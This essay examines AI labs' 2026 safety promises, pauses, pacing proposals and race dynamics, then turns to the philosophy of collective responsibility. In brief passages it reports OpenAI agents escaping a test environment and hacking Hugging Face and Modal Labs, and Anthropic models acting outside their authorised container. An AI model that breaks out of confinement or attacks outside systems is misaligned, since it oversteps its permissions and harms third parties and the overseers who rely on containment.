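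Events in the autumn of 2026 are some evidence against a strong version of the theory. Bessent said there would be no day after tomorrow if China won, and within three weeks the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Harsh language did not prevent them from cooperating, although it may have limited what they could agree on. The theory would look worse if China turned out to have begun a secret push for AGI before Americans started talking about a race, or if Chinese labs' spending rose and fell with profits and technical progress, whatever American politicians said.

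If China announced an AGI programme, people who had always believed in the race would say that China had finally admitted to it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could say that they had provoked the programme. That makes the plans China published in 2025 and 2026 valuable, because they record what its government said it wanted before any such programme existed.

### The physicist who left

Physicists in Britain and the United States had a similar fear in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission, and a German atomic bomb seemed quite possible. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, thought atomic bombs were wrong but believed Hitler could be deterred only if the Allies had them too. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, at Los Alamos.

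Late that year the physicist James Chadwick, who led the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat wrote in a 1985 article, "Leaving the Bomb Project", that he then lost his whole purpose in being at Los Alamos. He asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve. The officials who let him go insisted that he tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, so the Manhattan Project had almost no competition for most of its existence.

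Nearly everyone else stayed. Rotblat thought the most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue the Manhattan Project, so habit doesn't explain everyone's decision to stay. But the physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the danger from Germany, and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said. He called his failure to remember his original reason immoral.

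An AI executive could fairly say that his situation is harder than Rotblat's. By the end of 1944 Germany was losing the war and had no time to begin again, whereas China could start an AGI programme at any point, and no intelligence report could rule that out for good. But someone who races because China might one day race will always have a reason to continue, and that reason will depend little on what China is doing.

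A race against one rival can also draw in others. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on fission, a silence the Americans had imposed to keep their discoveries from Germany. He guessed that the Americans and British were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

Rotblat recalled that at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down forty years later, but Groves testified to much the same in 1954, saying he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. Groves also oversaw the mission that searched Europe for evidence of a German bomb, so he would be among the first to learn that Germany had dropped out of the race, but by then he already saw Russia as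 the opponent.

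## Promises to slow down, and what became of them

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when his reason for joining it disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote down in advance what would make them stop or slow down. If competition leaves them no choice, we would expect them to break such promises when keeping them became a competitive disadvantage, and to ask for rules that would let them act more responsibly.

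### Conditions written in advance

When OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, its leaders were worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. They would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

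Anyone who relies on the replacement argument ought to make a promise like this. But OpenAI's leaders kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might do everything better than people in one or two years, which roughly matches the Charter's example. The two companies went on competing, and OpenAI could defend this by saying that it was just as close, or that Anthropic was not the kind of project it had in mind.

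Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more specific. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the policy required Anthropic to have better protection against misuse and theft. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It could loosen these rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

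The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

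Both clauses turn the futility claim into company policy. They are reasonable up to a point, because terrorists who can already get help from one company's model gain less from a second. But under these clauses, one careless release could lower standards at two other companies. Both clauses also apply only when someone else has moved first or is about to, so they don't excuse a company that takes the lead in creating the danger.

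### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy and dropped the promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "nonbinding" and will grade itself on. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models and its defences against them. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models at the time required outside review.

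Anthropic retained one promise to delay. Time magazine, which saw the policy before its release, reported that the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. A RAND report had described security that could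 withstand the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and as probably requiring help from the national security agencies.

These official reasons mostly concern whether Anthropic could keep its promise, and none is quite that rivals would overtake it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, came closer to that argument when he doubted that keeping the promise would do any good. He told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

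Anthropic's own account of the policy's first two years casts some doubt on his view. The company reported that it introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and it credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Anthropic changed the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the cost to be much higher.

Holden Karnofsky, who did not work at Anthropic when it made its original promises but later argued for the change there, defended it. He thinks nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding rules wisely, so a company that kept to them might stop at the wrong point or for the wrong reason. In his forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, he explains that he had hoped such policies would be a testbed for regulation, because governments can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow. The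 companies' promises need not be unbreakable for this to work. He also wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power.

In the best-known criticism, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit openly that it would not keep its promises, but objects that people had relied on them. When a critic said in an online discussion that the original policy's conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded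 that he and some colleagues had shown poor judgement in making the old commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who disputes the story of a race with China, argued that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable. If a company keeps its word only when the politics are favourable, its promise was only a prediction of what it would do.

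Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic was now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first, whereas its earlier exception had applied only when a rival had crossed them or was about to. This weakens any excuse based on competition, because a company can't claim that its rivals' recklessness made its own restraint pointless unless those rivals have actually been reckless.

Another critic, I.M.J. McInnis, wrote that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon things that were good for human survival, it should be "screaming from the rooftops" about them. Instead, Amodei had opened many of his essays by dismissing the idea of a pause. McInnis thought AI companies could help create the political will they said was lacking.

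### One company's halt and a joint statement

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI, according to Axios. It did not offer to stop alone. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

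OpenAI did stop some of its work unilaterally. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and, during the same attack, hacked the computing firm Modal Labs. The training pause that followed covered only parts of its frontier-model development, Axios later reported. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased research model that had taken part in the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it.

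OpenAI had a strong reason to act, since another breach might have brought lawsuits or a government order. It also gave up little that it planned to sell. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had never intended to release the research model and that no model planned for release was involved. Still, OpenAI stopped without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same.

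It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its written promise. In its safety policy, it pledged to pause development if the risk reached the highest level, "critical", until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the attack might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote in late July. Such a promise depends on the company being willing to declare that the condition has been met. Anthropic had found the same difficulty with its biological tests, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

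The lab employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The statement called for tools to slow all frontier AI development, but did not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, only the ability to pause later. Someone trapped in a race might well ask for this, but asking required almost no sacrifice from the companies.

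### Three steps and a White House accord

On 12 September Amodei proposed his own plan for pacing, in which outsiders would confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe. The plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
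2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. That would make later promises easier to check, but a lab can admit evaluators and still continue at full speed. He also set a limit on the second step, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies gave up more than their lead over authoritarian countries.

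The heads of three other labs endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown that year, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

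Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that, despite all this agreement, nobody had named a forthcoming frontier model that would be delayed as a result. Altman's decision about OpenAI's shares was more concrete than a social media post, but a private company can train models just as fast as a public one.

The Trump administration had rejected the calls to slow down, but on 29 September the president and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the firms promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day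 of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore supported something close to Amodei's first step but did not adopt his second.

Anthropic carried out the first step in October, when it gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently but may have to delay publication or remove confidential information. Within about two months of Amodei's promise, his main competitor had adopted a version of it. The accord may partly explain this, but OpenAI's move is still hard to reconcile with the idea that one lab's actions don't affect another's.

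### Six weeks

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. They would also have to undergo testing and auditing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. States could set stricter rules in most areas.

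Amodei then said that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

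Other measures diverted Anthropic's staff and cost it sales. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting and blocking dangerous uses, which delayed some launches. It had recently moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

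Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the lead. No rival had agreed to do the same. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before. In February Kaplan had said it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training. By November the company was delaying the training of its next model on its own and expected this to make the model safer.

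A few weeks before the essay, Anthropic had also announced that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy it abandoned in February would have required it to pause unless it could protect such a model from state-backed thieves. Anthropic has now delayed a model partly to improve that kind of security, but its managers decide when they are satisfied, whereas the old policy set a standard the company had to meet before going on.

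Some people doubted that the delay was real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement this public. The METR staff inside Anthropic could check this by comparing the company's earlier training plans with what its computers did in December.

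### "Agree not to build it"

On the night of Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had told Anthropic and OpenAI that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability and for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they did not slow down voluntarily, he added, everyone would know that they had only wanted regulatory capture.

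This is a good reply to any executive who claims to have no freedom. It is less helpful on what several companies could do together, because an agreement between rivals not to build a product is close to the cartel Sacks said he would not allow. According to Berkowitz, Sacks also spent that day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. If he believed that, he was daring the companies to do something he thought would harm the country, though he may have doubted that they would do it.

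Amodei answered part of the challenge in his second essay. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he demands that new rules leave existing liability in place, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing it had complied with the rules. Anthropic's delay also came before any government had offered it anything in return. But Sacks had advised the companies not to build superintelligence, and Amodei still intends to build very powerful AI, only more slowly.

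Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, explained why someone in Amodei's position might refuse to stop alone. Suppose that person thinks building AI quickly has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it but only 60% if a rival does. Leaving the race would then lower the overall chance of success, but a delay could still raise it. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of success is 70%. If a delay reduces its chance of finishing first to 40%, the overall chance still rises as long as the extra safety work raises the 80% figure above 85%. So even someone who accepts Dearnaley's numbers has to estimate how much safer each month of delay would make the model.

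Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored its law on frontier AI, looked at lobbying rather than essays. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do "the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores has his own quarrel with the industry, because Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped to launch, had campaigned against him, but other people can check the conduct he describes.

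OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the problem was the lack of such a policy. This does not explain why OpenAI opposed the audits. It might have a good reason, such as supporting audits in principle but objecting to a badly drafted bill, or preferring one federal law to many state ones. Unless it has such a reason, its lobbying is strong evidence against the claim that it wants someone to impose restraint on everybody, because audits that bind every lab put none of them at a disadvantage.

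Dave Karpf thought Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors was misleading. Supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who are there at a company's invitation have no such power. Karpf also asked who would pay them. If they earn far less than the staff beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will come from its investors. The arrangement reminded him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

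Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's reports, which partly answers this objection, but the company could still end the arrangement. Karpf's argument is in effect a case for making evaluators compulsory, which Amodei has also asked for. They disagree more about whether AI companies should help to write the rules. Karpf expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic, and he can point to the February policy change as a precedent.

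The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow accepts that the companies are trapped but does not think they are worried about danger. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) points out that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, and that many of OpenAI's best customers left for Claude almost overnight after a major update. Each company therefore has to keep spending on better models to hold on to its customers. A pact not to compete would free them from this, but it would be illegal and would leave the market to Chinese models, which he puts only four months behind. He suspects that fear of superintelligence gives the companies a respectable reason to ask for a legal exemption and protection from China.

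If the companies wanted only relief from competition, they would do best to keep racing until they got it. Anthropic slowed down first, which counts somewhat against Doctorow's theory, although six weeks might be a small sacrifice to look sincere. His theory also leaves open whether the public would benefit. An agreement that protected the companies' profits could still give safety researchers the time they need, just as a catch limit can make fishermen richer and save the fish.

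### What they have paid so far

Most of what the companies announced in 2026 has not happened yet. The table separates it from what they had already given up by early December.

| Measure | Already given up | Still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt in July | Some training time and the use of one research model | To pause development if it reaches "critical" risk |
| OpenAI's decision on its shares | A public sale in 2026 | To use the time for safety work |
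| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Some secrecy | To keep them there and let them report freely |
| Anthropic's paused releases | Revenue from launches that slipped | To wait until its classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's staff moves | Dozens of people's work on capabilities | To complete the move of more than 100 others |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A start in November | To wait until January, or longer if necessary |
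| Anthropic's waiting period | Little so far | To wait 14 days after training each new frontier model |
| The White House accord | Little so far | To carry out audits and strengthen board oversight |

The costs in the middle column are modest. OpenAI found private investors in November, so postponing its share sale did not leave it short of money. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Having just raised a great deal of money, Anthropic could afford to wait. These measures are good evidence that the leading labs can slow down by weeks without their rivals' consent, but much weaker evidence about whether one lab could survive a delay of a year.

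January will be a harder test for Anthropic. If the new model's security is still not good enough and a rival has caught up, another six weeks will hurt the company more than the first six did. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so.

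## Who answers for what many people do together

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, and critics mostly blame him and a few other chief executives for the race. But thousands of people help build frontier models. Some OpenAI employees trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, others built the test environment the agents broke out of, and others set the task. Investors paid for the computers, and other companies supplied the chips. If everyone involved can say they did very little, there may be nobody left to blame.

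Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used "the problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many officials contribute to a government policy in different ways. One common answer holds the person at the top responsible for everything, even for what subordinates hid from him. Another holds the whole organisation responsible, which treats a minister and the newest clerk alike. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused, and how freely and knowingly. Officials make excuses on both counts, saying that someone else would have done the same or that they had no choice.

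In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included faulty software, a design without the safety locks of earlier models, and a manufacturer slow to believe the hospitals. Besides many hands, she described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four barriers for machine learning. A lab that says its agents "went rogue" is blaming the computer, although its own staff decided how to train and confine them.

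### Three ways to end up with nobody to blame

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues define the problem more narrowly, as cases where we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Their conditions for blaming a person include knowledge, causal influence and freedom to act otherwise. These conditions help to separate three difficulties that people often confuse.

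**Someone may clearly be at fault, but outsiders can't find out who.** In August 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar asked Amodei about several security incidents that involved Anthropic's models. He requested the logs and asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. Better records and outside inspectors can solve this.

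**Nobody did enough to deserve much blame.** Suppose twenty teams each cut one day from their safety tests, and the company releases a model with twenty fewer days of testing than it needed. Everyone may know what happened, so more records won't help. The company needs someone whose job is to track the total time cut.

If a release needs approval from three of five managers and all five approve it, each can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without her vote. This is the futility claim again, applied inside one company. Giving each manager a veto would remove the excuse.

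### Small shares, complicity and the guilt of a company

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an act can be wrong even if it makes no noticeable difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Like Glover with his bandits, Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because their acts together cause great suffering.

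We can reach a similar conclusion about AI with arithmetic. Suppose a thousand engineers together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The average engineer's share is a thousandth of a point, or 80,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. This assumes that the project would have been less dangerous without her. If the lab would otherwise have hired someone just as good, her effect may be close to zero.

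Christopher Kutz, an American philosopher of law, thinks she is accountable even then. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do, or a harm that others cause, are accountable for it, whatever difference they make. He gives the example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed at home. If the raid was wrong, in his view, each was accountable for it because each meant to do his part.

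On Kutz's view, an engineer who helps train OpenAI's models answers for what OpenAI builds, even if the company could replace her within a week. His view is harder to apply to the race itself, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to beat each other, and she doesn't intend to do her part in a project they share. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (2024) offers a principle that doesn't require a shared project. It argues that people who knowingly and avoidably emit greenhouse gases become members of a group that is morally responsible for the harm, and that they should take all possible steps to renounce that membership, for example by emitting less. For an AI researcher, the equivalent might be resigning or refusing to work on certain projects.

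Other philosophers blame the company itself. Suppose three managers agree that their company should release a model only if it has passed its tests, its safeguards work and customers urgently need it. They vote separately on whether each condition is met.

| | Has it passed? | Do the safeguards work? | Is the need urgent? | Personal conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | Don't release |
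| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | Don't release |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | Don't release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company releases it |

A company's voting procedure can lead it to go ahead with a release that all three of its managers think is a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit used cases of this kind to argue that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. In this example, any of the managers could have objected to the voting procedure when she saw where it was leading.

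Holding a company responsible still makes sense, because it has money to compensate victims and can change its own rules. But its shareholders pay any fine, while the managers who made the decision may keep their jobs, so punishing the company is a poor substitute for holding those managers responsible.

### Mice, markets and decisive votes

The German economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a mouse die, in an experiment published in 2013 as "Morals and Markets". Each participant who decided alone could either take €10 and have the researchers kill a healthy young mouse, or refuse the money and save it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment. About 46% of these participants took the money.

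Other participants traded in a market. Each seller had a mouse in her care and bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, and if they made a deal, the mouse was killed. With one buyer and one seller, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the pattern but attributed it to repetition, because the traders faced the choice over ten rounds and the people who decided alone faced it once. Repetition would be just as worrying an explanation for AI labs, because they decide whether to release a new model several times a year.

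Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber then removed the trading and studied what happens when one person's choice is rarely decisive. In an experiment they published in 2020, they put people into groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. About 59% took it, compared with about 46% of those who decided alone about one mouse. People who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more willing to take the money. A refusal was indeed unlikely to matter, because it saved the mice only if the other seven people also refused. If each refused as often as people deciding alone did, all seven would refuse in about one group in 75. The researchers found the same effect in an experiment with charitable donations, and it grew when they repeated the experiment.

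These results probably apply better to a lab's engineers than to its chief executive. An engineer's position is much like that of one of the eight, whereas a chief executive who can cancel a release is closer to the person who decides alone. Unlike any of the participants, he is also known to the public, has billions of dollars at stake, and may sincerely believe that his product will save lives. About four in ten group members refused the money although refusing would almost certainly achieve nothing, so we shouldn't assume that everyone in a large organisation will go along with what it does.

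### What each of them can do

**The chief executive** can delay a model or cancel it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The company said it would still release the model broadly, but would initially reserve its most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers.

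**The board** can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he had tried to remove one director, Helen Toner, over an academic paper he thought too critical of the company's safety work. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. An OpenAI director today could reasonably doubt that she would win such a fight, but she could still ask questions and put her objections on record.

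**Senior researchers** know the most about the danger, and a lab can't easily replace them. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most influence inside a lab are also the least able to claim ignorance. Some have used their influence in public. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the need for defensive AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But nine days earlier, OpenAI had started to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The public doesn't know whether Pachocki opposed that decision.

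**An ordinary engineer** has little power alone, but OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much engineers have together. Employees have also used that power against their own company's plans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's. By contrast, the employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing did not threaten to stop work.

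**Investors** decide whether a lab can afford its next model. Amazon and Nvidia may have reasons both to dislike the race and to welcome it. They have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so one lab's gain is partly their loss on the other, but they also sell computing equipment or services to the competing labs. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, has also invested in both labs. He told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). An investor who asks for clear rules may also want restraint, but asking for rules doesn't make the investment conditional on restraint.

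Chip and cloud suppliers can refuse a customer or attach conditions to a sale. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported reports of mass surveillance. A supplier can therefore act on its judgement of how a powerful customer uses its computers. By contrast, Amazon's and Google's long-term contracts with Anthropic discourage Anthropic from slowing down.

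Governments can force a lab to stop. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Governments can also pressure a lab to go further than it considers safe. Earlier that year the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its demands on safety grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). When the Trump administration rejected a slowdown in September, it could not claim that it lacked the power to act, since it had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

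### Shareholders and the pressure to sell

Anthropic filed confidentially for its share listing in June 2026 and spent the following months warning the public about its products. The company acknowledges existential risks in its prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Anyone who bought the shares after reading the prospectus would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about those risks.

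Executives often cite shareholders as a constraint, and at many public companies a chief executive who gave up revenue for safety could lose his job. Outside shareholders can't vote Amodei out, because he and six colleagues control a majority of the votes. They can still sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, Anthropic will find it more expensive to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. Amodei can therefore fairly argue that restraint would cost Anthropic money, but not that its new owners would overrule him.

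Shares also give employees a reason to stay. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept some financial interest in the race.

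Some of his former colleagues suspect that money will decide the matter. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Those who understood the dangers told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its delay in training a recent model.

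These sources were anonymous and described a fear about future decisions, but their warnings still affect how we should judge the executives. If one of these models later does serious harm, the executives of the company that made it will not be able to say that nobody there foresaw it.

### Staying or leaving

Coxon had worked on pretraining, not safety, at both companies. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he asked other researchers whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He thought pressure to race would eventually make Anthropic cut corners on safety, though he did not accuse it of having already done so. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead, and he objected to private companies making this decision alone.

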